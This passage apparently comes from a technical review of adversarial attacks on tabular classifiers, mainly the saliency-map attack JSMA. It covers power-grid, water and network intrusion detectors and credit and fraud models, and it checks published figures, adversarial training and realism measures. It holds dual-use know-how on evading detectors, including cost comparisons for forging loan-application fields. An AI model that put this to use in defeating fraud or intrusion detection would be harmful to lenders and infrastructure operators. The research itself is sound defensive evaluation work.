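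The preprint's results for the "original test set" seem to describe the training data. J48's counts add up to 13,725 benign and 33,301 malicious rows, exactly the numbers left after the test set is removed. The counts give an F1 of 0.88, close to the 0.87 that J48 scored in cross-validation, which tests each tenth of the training data on a model trained on the other nine tenths. The reported test score was only 0.66, so these counts can't be the baseline for the attack.

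In the journal version, the headline losses are 6 points for the forest and 11 for J48. Here the benign results have changed places. On the original test set, the forest classifies 5,556 benign rows correctly and J48 classifies 5,253. In the results for altered data, the forest has 5,253 and J48 has 5,556, although the attack left the benign rows alone. Giving each model its own benign results produces these scores:

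| Model | Setting | Malicious rows detected, of 3,596 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Unaltered rows | 1,930 (54%) | 0.61 |
| Random forest | θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | 1,206 (34%) | 0.55 |
| Random forest | θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 2,206 (61%) | 0.63 |
| J48 | Unaltered rows | 2,013 (56%) | 0.60 |
| J48 | θ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 984 (27%) | 0.51 |
| J48 | θ = 0.6, γ = 0.1 | 2,455 (68%) | 0.63 |

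With the correction, the forest score of 0.55 and the best J48 score of 0.63 both match the text. Without it, they would be 0.53 and 0.65. The corrected counts give J48 a loss of between 8 and 9 points, so its headline loss of 11 points remains unexplained.

The F1 scores understate how much the attack reduced detection at its most damaging settings. The forest's F1 score fell by 6 points, but its detection rate fell from 54% to 34%, and J48's detection rate roughly halved. The weighted F1 score falls less because 71% of the rows in the journal version's test set are benign, and the attack doesn't change them. Malicious rows were the majority in the preprint's test set, so the F1 losses in the two versions aren't directly comparable.

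### Weak detectors before the attack

In the journal version, a detector that labelled every row benign would have a weighted F1 of 0.60, the same as J48 and 0.01 below the forest. The forest did detect 54% of the malicious rows, but it also raised false alarms on 38% of the benign ones, so no operator could use it even without an attack.

Yet the forest scored 0.94 in cross-validation and J48 scored 0.87. A gap of about 30 points is hard to explain if the researchers split the data at random, because the test rows should then resemble the training rows. The different class balance can't account for it, because a forest that recognised over 90% of each class would still do so in a test set with more benign rows. This forest recognised only 54% of the malicious rows and 62% of the benign ones. Nearly identical neighbouring measurements don't explain the gap either, because they would inflate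 the score on a randomly chosen test set as much as the cross-validation score.

The gap could be explained if the researchers scaled the training and test sets separately, each by its own minimum and maximum. The same physical voltage could then become 0.48 in one set and 0.52 in the other, on opposite sides of a tree's threshold. This would fit the odd values in the example rows, but neither version gives enough detail to check it.

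If the unaltered test rows were already on the wrong side of many thresholds, the experiment doesn't show how JSMA affects a working detector. A small shift could push some rows back to the correct side, which might be why detection improved under so many settings.

### Repeat tests on power, water and network data

A later experiment on the same power data had a much better baseline. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025), in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, split the data evenly between an imagined defender and an attacker, with equal numbers of malicious and benign rows in each half. Their random forest classified 84.7% of unaltered test rows correctly and XGBoost 94.6%. The data alone therefore probably doesn't explain the poor baseline in the Anthi study.

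JSMA still reduced the accuracy of both models by more than 20 points. The table below also includes results from two other studies. Alshehhi (2025) tested a random forest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, a student project at Cardiff that Anthi supervised. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) attacked logistic regression and a neural network, but no tree-based models, in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*. They report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random attack above a random benign row. Guessing would score 0.5.

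| Study | Surrogate | θ | γ | Target | Unaltered rows | After JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutua and colleagues | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Random forest | 84.7% accuracy | 64.2% |
| Mutua and colleagues | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | XGBoost | 94.6% accuracy | 70.9% |
| Mutua and colleagues | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Naive Bayes | 57.4% accuracy | 29.3% |
| Alshehhi | Not in abstract | 0.1 | 0.4 | Random forest | Not in abstract | 76% accuracy |
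| Moradpoor and colleagues | Apparently none | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.1 | Logistic regression | 0.755 AUC | 0.703 |
| Moradpoor and colleagues | Apparently none | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.1 | Neural network | 0.99 AUC | 0.72 |

(Naive Bayes, the third model in the power-grid test, estimates each feature's evidence for a class separately and combines the results.)

From their description, Mutua and colleagues seem to have altered only the malicious rows, which make up half of the test set. If so, the forest's 20.6-point loss in accuracy came entirely from that half, where detection fell by about 41 points. Detection fell by about 27 points at the worst setting in the Anthi preprint.

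It isn't clear how they made the examples. They write that the attacker created them on a random forest, XGBoost and naive Bayes, then transferred them between the models. JSMA can't run directly on the first two, so they must have used a neural network as a substitute at some stage, or the attack must have worked differently from their description. Without θ and γ, the random forest's result can't be compared with any particular setting in the Anthi study.

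Another doubt is that the paper's example row may not be independent evidence of how the attack behaves. One voltage angle in the row goes from 0.7545 to 0.7550, then 0.7650, and finally 1 as θ and γ rise. These values are almost the same as those in the journal version of the Anthi study, including the jump to 1 at θ = γ = 0.9.

Its other columns show the frequency reading rising from about 60 Hz to more than 62 Hz. Mutua and colleagues infer that an undetected attack of this kind could damage equipment, since problems can arise above 60.3 Hz. But JSMA changed the readings the detector received, not the grid's actual frequency. A simple alarm for frequencies above 60.3 Hz would alert an operator to most of these altered readings even if the forest did not detect them.

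In *Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, Da Silva Júnior, Quincozes and colleagues describe their attack more precisely. They trained a multilayer perceptron on the defender's training data and set both θ and γ to 0.1. They attacked three single models, including a decision tree, and four ensembles, including a random forest and XGBoost. They measured each model's F1 before and after the attack on the power data and on a second dataset, of messages between devices in an electrical substation. The ensembles did better against JSMA than the single models, and the random forest was the best of the ensembles. This agrees with the Anthi study, in which the forest usually held up better than J48.

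The water-treatment test by Moradpoor and colleagues has only four features: temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and the voltage of one pump. A budget of γ = 0.1 is therefore less than half a feature. But the attack lowered both models' scores, so it must have changed at least one feature, or 25% of them. Moradpoor and colleagues later describe the range from 0.02 to 0.2 as the share of features to change, not the size of the change. That would be even harder to apply, because even the maximum, 20% of four features, is less than one feature.

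Reported figures are also inconsistent in studies of ordinary network traffic. Zafar, Malik and Ul Haque (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based NIDS*, crafted examples on one neural network and tested them on another, using 80 features of benign traffic and denial-of-service attacks. Their abstract reports an accuracy loss of 26.58% for JSMA and 31.33% for a Carlini-Wagner attack, but their introduction gives 37% and 42%. The two JSMA figures differ by about 10 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between the two attacks in either section.

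### Whether weak settings do the most harm

Alshehhi reports that performance declined most under low-intensity attacks, with JSMA accuracy of 76% at θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4 as an example. These settings resemble the worst ones for J48 and the forest in the Anthi study (θ of 0.1 or 0.2 and γ between 0.3 and 0.5). The similarity is not strong independent confirmation, because the same researcher supervised the project and may have supplied the same data and code.

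The size of the loss also can't be judged from the 76% without the accuracy on unaltered rows, because a fall from 94% would be serious but one from 79% would not. Comparing only the scores after the attack would be misleading, since Alshehhi's forest was more accurate under attack than the journal version's forest was on unaltered rows (59%).

The other studies don't settle the question. Mutua and colleagues give only one JSMA result per model, and da Silva Júnior and colleagues set θ and γ to the same value. For FGSM, which changes every column, the evidence points in both directions. Alshehhi reports a low accuracy of 64% at a limit of only ε = 0.01. In the test by Mutua and colleagues, a random forest's accuracy fell steadily as the limit rose:

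| FGSM limit, ε | Random forest | XGBoost | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 94.6% | 57.4% |
| 0.001 | 82.7% | 92.4% | 55.3% |
| 0.05 | 78.4% | 88.0% | 52.9% |
| 0.45 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 32.1% |

The Anthi study doesn't show a consistent advantage for small JSMA steps against a power-grid detector. In the journal version, the forest's F1 was just as low at θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.7 as at θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, and J48's F1 rose at θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, one of the weakest settings. Large steps might still help the detector, because raising a voltage or current to its maximum could make a row look like a fault or a false reading, which the forest has learned to associate with attacks.

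Repeating the whole experiment would show whether the pattern is stable. A surrogate trained from a different random start could have a different decision boundary, so JSMA might choose different columns and the worst setting might change. Anthi and colleagues report one result per setting before adversarial training. The papers by Mutua and colleagues and by Moradpoor and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error ranges either.

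Chance in the choice of test rows is a smaller problem. With 3,596 independent rows, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of less than 2 points, so the forest's fall from 54% to 34% is much too large to be due to chance. The real margin is probably wider, because many rows come from consecutive moments of the same event. Even so, repeating the training of the surrogate and the trees matters more. It would also help to choose the worst setting on one set of rows and measure the loss on another, since the lowest of many scores tends to exaggerate the effect.

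### Adversarial training

Anthi and colleagues then added altered rows, labelled as malicious, to the training data and retrained both models. In the preprint, they used a random 20% of the altered rows from each model's worst setting, or about 4,500. The retrained forest reached an F1 of 0.76 and J48 reached 0.80. They report gains of 2 and 11 points, measured from each model's highest score on altered rows before retraining. Measured from each model's lowest score, the gains would be 25 points for the forest, which had scored 0.51, and 34 for J48. Neither comparison is ideal, because a fair one would use the same setting before and after retraining.

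The random forest's F1 score improved at every setting, while J48's rose significantly at only about 30% of settings. Anthi and colleagues conclude that the random forest is more robust, although J48's best score was higher.

The scores of 0.76 and 0.80 match a simple upper limit. Suppose that retraining leaves a model's benign results unchanged but makes it detect every malicious row. The preprint's forest would then have these results:

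- 22,362 malicious rows detected and none missed
- 2,840 benign rows classified correctly
- 6,149 benign rows classified as malicious

Its weighted F1 would be 0.76. The same calculation for J48, which raised 5,327 false alarms, gives 0.80. The retrained models may therefore have detected nearly all the altered rows at their best settings while raising false alarms on 68% and 59% of the benign ones. Other combinations of errors could produce the same scores, but it would be a coincidence for both to match.

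A model can score better on altered attacks just by labelling more rows malicious. To rule that out, the researchers would have to report false alarms and performance on the original test set after retraining. The preprint gives only new cross-validation scores, 0.94 for the forest and 0.89 for J48, and cross-validation had already predicted the test results poorly.

The journal version has a better design. Anthi and colleagues drew ten random samples of 10% of the altered rows, trained a model with each, and averaged the ten F1 scores. They also left the setting used for training out of the test (θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 for the forest, θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for J48). They don't report how much the ten scores varied, and did not repeat the attack itself.

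Leaving out a setting doesn't fully separate the training and test data. Each malicious row appears at every setting, so one altered version can be in the training data while another is in the test set. Two versions made with the same θ may even be identical, because JSMA stops once it fools the surrogate. A stricter test would keep every version of a row out of the test set if any version was in the training data.

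The journal version reports the same best scores as the preprint, 0.76 and 0.80, but describes them as gains of 11 and 17 points over the highest earlier scores. With their original numbers of false alarms, the forest could reach at most 0.74 and J48 at most 0.71, even if they detected every attack. Since the reported scores exceed these limits, either retraining also reduced the false alarms or the scores were carried over from the preprint by mistake. The first explanation would be surprising, because each sample of about 360 altered rows added little more than 1% to the training set and contained no benign rows.

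Alshehhi compared adversarial training with two other defences. One combined a random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. The other was a feature partition forest, which divides the features among its members so that changing one column affects only part of the vote. Adversarial training restored the detector's performance, but the feature partition forest was the most consistent across settings. Its F1 under strong JSMA changes was 0.90, higher than the baseline. Heavy changes may have made the attacks easier to recognise, as may also have happened with the Anthi forest at θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

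A test on water-treatment data shows how badly a forest trained on JSMA examples can fail. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, the researchers used JSMA to create training data, not to evade a finished detector. They crafted 112,480 altered rows on a multilayer perceptron and combined them with 410,400 rows from normal operation. They then trained a decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees, and tested them on a recording with 53,900 attack rows and 396,019 normal ones. They don't state θ or γ. The best results were:

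| Model | Attack rows detected | Normal rows wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 31,973 (59%) | 65 | 95% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Boosted trees | 34,060 (63%) | 0 | 95% |

The forest labelled every row normal and still had 88% accuracy, because 88% of the rows were normal. Its recall was 1.0 and its F1 was 0.94 because the researchers calculated both for the normal class. The decision tree was unstable, and in its worst result it detected only 46 of the 53,900 attack rows. The paper gives worst, average and best results but not the number of runs. The decision tree's "average" counts are identical to its worst ones, although its average accuracy is higher.

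The researchers present the boosted trees' result as evidence that JSMA examples can prepare a detector for real attacks it has never seen. But they made the altered rows from the same recording they used for the test. The number of altered rows is a quarter of that recording's 449,919 rows, rounded up, so the attack probably altered a sample of both normal and attack rows. The boosted trees may therefore have trained on slightly changed copies of the attacks they later detected. Testing the trees on attacks from a separate recording would avoid this problem.

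## Credit and fraud models: when few changes are not small changes

A loan officer may care more about which features an attacker changed, and by how much, than about how many. One large change to income can be easier to notice than five small changes elsewhere. JSMA tries to change as few features as possible, so it may produce a more suspicious application than an attack that makes more but smaller changes.

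### One large change against five small ones

Suppose a loan applicant is 1.5 points short of approval. In this invented model, income adds 3 points over its full range, and each of the other columns adds 2. Two altered versions of the application both reach the approval line:

| Column | Range | Original | One large change | Five small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €0 to €10,000 | €2,500 | **€7,500** | €2,500 |
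| Years at address | 0 to 20 | 4 | 4 | **7** |
| Months with current bank | 0 to 120 | 24 | 24 | **42** |
| Months with phone number | 0 to 100 | 20 | 20 | **35** |
| Years since first credit card | 0 to 20 | 5 | 5 | **8** |
| Optional form fields completed | 0% to 100% | 60% | 60% | **75%** |

On a scale from 0 to 1, income rises by 0.5 in the first version, and each of the other columns rises by 0.15 in the second. To compare the two, suppose a reviewer pays five times as much attention to income as to any other column. A weighted distance with v = 1 for income and v = 0.2 for the rest is then:

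weighted distance = √(the sum of (vᵢ × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ))² over all features i)

Suppose also that a forged payslip costs the attacker €200 and false evidence for any other column costs €20.

| Measure | One large change | Five small changes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | **1** | 5 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | **0.15** |
| Weighted distance | 0.5 | **0.07** |
| Cost of forgery | €200 | **€100** |

Only L0 favours the income change. The forgery cost resembles L0 because a payslip costs the same to forge whatever salary it shows. If the payslip also cost €20, the income version would be the cheaper one. A general budget can combine both kinds of cost:

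cost = the sum of (fᵢ + cᵢ × |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|) over all changed features i

Here f is the fixed penalty for changing a column at all, and c is the penalty that grows with the size of the change. L0 is the special case in which every f is 1 and every c is 0, so it is a reasonable budget when all columns are about equally hard to falsify, which is rarely true of a loan application.

JSMA would choose income first in this example because income has the largest derivative. A simple way to make the attack account for the column weights would be to divide each derivative by its column's weight v. This would reverse the order, with 3 ÷ 1 = 3 for income and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 for each of the others.

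A few attacks already use real costs. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one by Kireev and colleagues that assigns a cost to every permitted change to a row and searches for the cheapest sequence of changes that leads to a different prediction. Another, CoEvA2, measures success against a credit-scoring model partly by how much money the bank loses.

### LowProFool and weighted changes

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, built an attack around a weighted distance like the one above. They assume that an expert checks the columns most relevant to the decision, so the attacker should rely on the others. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for a change r that minimises:

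g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ × ‖v ⊙ r‖

L is the model's error when the target class t is treated as the correct answer, so lowering L pushes the row towards t. The second term is the weighted distance, where v ⊙ r multiplies each column's change by that column's weight. A larger λ makes the attack avoid important columns more strongly, but the attack may then fail to change the prediction.

LowProFool starts with no change and repeatedly adjusts all the columns in the direction that lowers g. It keeps each value within the range seen in the data. After a fixed number of iterations, it returns the successful row with the smallest weighted distance.

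Ballet and colleagues did not ask experts for the weights. They used the absolute correlation between each column and the outcome as a substitute. They compared LowProFool with FGSM and DeepFool, which estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary, on 250 test rows from each of four credit datasets:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Average distance | Average weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
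| German credit | LowProFool | 94.0% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| German credit | DeepFool | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| German credit | FGSM | 19.2% | 19.69 | 5.683 |
| Credit card default | LowProFool | 85.6% | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | DeepFool | 99.6% | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Credit card default | FGSM | 58.8% | 1.122 | 0.245 |
| Australian credit | LowProFool | 96.8% | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| Australian credit | DeepFool | 100% | 0.500 | 0.263 |
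| Australian credit | FGSM | 0% | – | – |
| Lending Club | LowProFool | 94.4% | 0.124 | 0.014 |
| Lending Club | DeepFool | 99.6% | 0.107 | 0.024 |
| Lending Club | FGSM | 0% | – | – |

LowProFool moved rows further than DeepFool in total, but its weighted distance was 20% to 60% smaller. The text gives 60% as the ratio between the two attacks on the credit card data, but the table implies a ratio of 40%, which is a 60% reduction. The averages cover only successful attempts, so they leave out the rows on which LowProFool failed, which were probably the hardest.

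LowProFool's weighted distance is lower partly because it minimises this measure and the other two attacks don't. On the Australian data, the weighted change was nearly four times the distance to the most similar real applicant, so those altered rows were fairly conspicuous.

LowProFool does not limit the number of columns it changes. It can make tiny changes to all of them, the opposite of what JSMA does. The LowProFool experiment did not include JSMA. It also dropped unordered categories and treated whole-number columns as continuous, which avoided much of what makes real credit data difficult.

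He and colleagues use four measures instead of one weighted distance:

- Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original.
- Sparsity is the number of changed columns.
- Deviation is how far the altered row lies from the usual distribution of the data.
- Sensitivity is how much the attack changes columns whose values normally vary little.

The last two can make a small change count as large. If the standard deviation of "months with phone number" is 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, the change of 0.15 in the loan example is three standard deviations.

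*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks, including LowProFool, on three models and five datasets. Among the three attacks with no fixed limit on distance, LowProFool made more noticeable changes than DeepFool and a Carlini-Wagner attack. On sensitivity, it was no better than FGSM and PGD. This is likely because LowProFool puts only a small penalty on changing columns that are weakly correlated with the outcome, even if those columns vary little.

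### Tests on credit and fraud data

No study of credit or fraud models appears to report a JSMA test with its θ, γ, feature count and success rate. Existing tests use other attacks, so they can't show which JSMA settings would succeed.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, 2021) adapted three attacks that need only the model's outputs. ZOO estimates derivatives by querying the model with slightly different inputs. Boundary and HopSkipJump start from a row that already receives the desired label and move it towards the original. A custom distance measure discouraged changes to fields that people check. All three attacks succeeded every time on the German credit data, with no unrealistic values and no changes to fields the attacker couldn't edit. Boundary altered 64% fewer of the fields that people check, and ZOO and HopSkipJump each altered 16% fewer.

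In a test on a fraud detector in commercial use, only 13.6% of the altered frauds got through. The data and the model both differed from those in the German credit experiment, so it isn't clear why the rate was so much lower. Still, the result shows that perfect success on a public dataset need not carry over to a deployed system.

Biarese's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano may be an exception to the lack of JSMA tests, since it adapts a saliency-map attack. It also adapts Cartella's three attacks, FGSM and a repeated version of FGSM.

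*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied FGSM to a logistic regression model that detects card fraud. The paper used a dataset of 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, with 80% for training and the rest for testing. With ε = 2.2, the share of fraud that the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. In the paper's example row, all 30 columns changed by 2.2. The amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time advanced by 2.2 seconds, both trivial changes.

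The other 28 columns come from principal component analysis, which replaces the original transaction fields with weighted sums of them. Changing one original field usually changes many of these sums. The number of columns changed in an attack on this popular dataset, whether by JSMA or another method, is therefore a poor guide to how many original fields an attacker would have to change.

Fok and colleagues also found that detection stayed at 56% when ε exceeded 2.2. They suggest that larger changes may make the rows unrealistic or push them past the decision boundary in a way that no longer affects the result. Neither explanation fits logistic regression, because FGSM lowers every row's fraud score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a large enough ε must hide every fraud. The plateau probably comes from how they ran the attack.

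*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise on Lending Club data, changing only columns that an applicant can influence. Training on one gradient-based attack also protected the models against other gradient-based attacks, but did little against the noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. In images, salt-and-pepper noise sets scattered pixels to their minimum or maximum, which resembles JSMA with θ = 1, except that the pixels are chosen at random. Defences against small changes to every column may therefore leave a model exposed to large changes in a few.

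### Which realism criteria researchers use

The review of 53 studies by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows how unusual it is to test whether an altered row looks believable:

| Criterion | Studies that considered it |
|---|---|
| Attack success | 53 |
| Validity of the altered row | 44 |
| Suitability of the dataset | 30 |
| Performance against defences | 19 |
| Efficiency | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
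| Plausibility to a person or expert | 11 |
| Preservation of the row's real meaning | 6 |

Studies often check validity only partially. Thirty-eight studies cover permitted values and data types, 33 cover columns that the attacker can't change, and 28 cover relationships between columns. Only 13 cover all three.

The studies also define plausibility differently. Some only round values that must be whole numbers and keep each value within its observed range. The €7,500 income in the loan example would pass these checks. Others measure the distance to the nearest real row. Kireev and colleagues object to requiring plausibility at all, arguing that an attack is a threat if it achieves its aim with a valid row, however odd the row looks. The objection is fair where no one reviews the applications, but not where an expert or an anomaly detector does.

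The review's tables list 19 attacks that use gradients, 21 that don't, 14 that train a model to generate the changes, and six hybrids. These add up to 60, but the text gives a total of 61, and its totals by method add up to 63. Most of the gradient-based attacks adapt methods designed for images. Those based on JSMA include Adaptive JSMA and an attack by Mathov and colleagues that converts columns of mixed types into continuous values, runs JSMA, and converts the result back into a valid row.

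### How often anomaly detectors notice sparse changes

An attack can change few columns and still produce a row that stands out. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate anomaly detector for each class and compared every altered row with genuine rows of the class the model assigned to it. For loans, this would mean comparing an applicant misclassified as a good risk with applicants who really are good risks.

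The two kinds of detector were an autoencoder, which flags rows it reconstructs badly, and an isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The attacks targeted random forests and three kinds of boosted-tree model. Five of the attacks used a neural-network surrogate and kept adding columns to the search until the surrogate misclassified one of the altered rows.

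On a dataset of Twitter accounts, these five attacks changed only about seven of 115 columns. The autoencoder still flagged every successful example for most of them, while the isolation forest missed them. The autoencoder's results on all three datasets were:

| Dataset | Columns | Columns the attacker could change | Altered rows flagged | Unaltered rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 115 | 109 | 100% for most attacks | 1.1–2.0% |
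| Intensive care patients | 74 | 45 | 60–90% for two attacks, far fewer for three | 3.8% |
| Video streaming | 23 | 9 | 85–100% | 0.2–1.4% |

Some of these rates represent very few rows. For example, when the attack chose columns at random, only five of the 182 Twitter rows (2.7%) fooled both the surrogate and the random forest.

Itzhakev and colleagues also tried to keep related columns consistent. For each dependent column, they trained a regression model to predict its value from the other columns, then updated it during the attack. This was necessary only for the intensive care data, where the detectors flagged fewer rows. The correction may have helped the attacks avoid detection, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

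JSMA makes no such correction, so the rows it alters could stand out more. But the percentages can't be applied directly to JSMA on loan data, because none of these attacks was JSMA and none of the datasets concerned credit.

A high detection rate may also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, ten of them altered, and a detector flags all ten along with 2% of the honest ones. The lender has to review about 210 applications to find the ten.

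### Attacks and benchmarks that enforce the rules

Newer attacks search for valid rows from the start instead of checking the rows afterwards. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe four of them:

- **CAPGD** adds penalties for broken rules to PGD's objective and repairs columns that must equal a formula, such as a total. It also adjusts its step size and restarts from random points.
- **MOEVA** keeps a population of altered rows and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. It balances misclassification, the size of the change and the rules, and needs only the model's outputs.
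- **CAA** runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MOEVA only on rows where CAPGD fails.
- **CaFA** learns rules from the data, uses a solver to make altered rows obey them, and limits the number of changed columns.

CaFA comes closest of the four to JSMA's aim of changing few columns. CAA is a sensible general test because it combines a fast search with one that doesn't need derivatives. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues find only limited evidence that hybrid attacks consistently beat strong single methods.

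TabularBench, a benchmark for tabular models, discards adversarial examples that break the rules for a valid row. If an attack fools a model with 95 of 100 rows but only 40 of the 95 are valid, its success rate is 40%. That figure could understate the risk if the attack ignored the rules while searching, because a search that followed them might have found valid versions of the other 55. Filtering therefore works best with attacks such as CAPGD that look for valid rows.

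AURORA, a tool by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, gives unrealistic examples less weight instead of discarding them. It runs five attacks, of which only a Carlini-Wagner attack needs derivatives. An example counts in full up to a threshold distance, T, and its weight falls to 10% by the time the distance reaches 2T. For C categorical features, the threshold is:

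T = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

This can be very lenient. If the six columns in the loan example run from 0 to 1 and each has a median of 0.5, T is 3, but the greatest possible distance between two rows is √6, or about 2.45. So an attack could move every column from one end of its range to the other without any reduction in weight.

AURORA adds a penalty for invalid categories, but as Silva and colleagues describe it, the penalty applies only to rows already past the threshold. A row that lists an applicant as both an owner and a renter could therefore escape the penalty. The constrained versions of the attacks avoid this by keeping only one category switched on.

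### Whether JSMA is still a strong enough test

JSMA remains useful for finding columns that a neural network relies on too heavily. Its output is a short, ordered list of changes that a credit analyst can read and question. It also targets a chosen class, so a lender whose model has several outcomes can test specifically for wrongful approval. Because it makes large changes to a few columns, it can expose weaknesses that tests with small changes to every column may miss.

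The saliency map attack is too weak to be the only test, however. Its greedy search can miss smaller sets of changes, as Carlini and Wagner showed on images. It also needs derivatives, so on the tree ensembles common in credit scoring it depends on a surrogate model, which may lead it to change the wrong columns. In the Twitter test by Itzhakev and colleagues, 2.8% of examples transferred to the random forest when the attack chose columns at random, compared with 73.3% when it chose them by their importance in a separately trained forest, even though both versions fooled the surrogate equally often.

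JSMA ignores dependencies between columns, which can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the applicant in the loan example repays €1,000 of debt a month and the model also uses the ratio of repayments to income. Raising income from €2,500 to €7,500 should lower the ratio from 40% to 13%, but JSMA would leave it at 40%, making the row inconsistent. It would also miss the extra points the lower ratio might earn, so a valid version of the same attack could succeed where JSMA fails.

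A high JSMA success rate on valid rows is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a model with a low rate may still be vulnerable. A lender with a neural network could run JSMA first and then CAA, with the same rules and list of columns that applicants can change. For a tree ensemble, MOEVA or an exact search would be a better starting point, with larger penalties for changing columns that loan officers verify.
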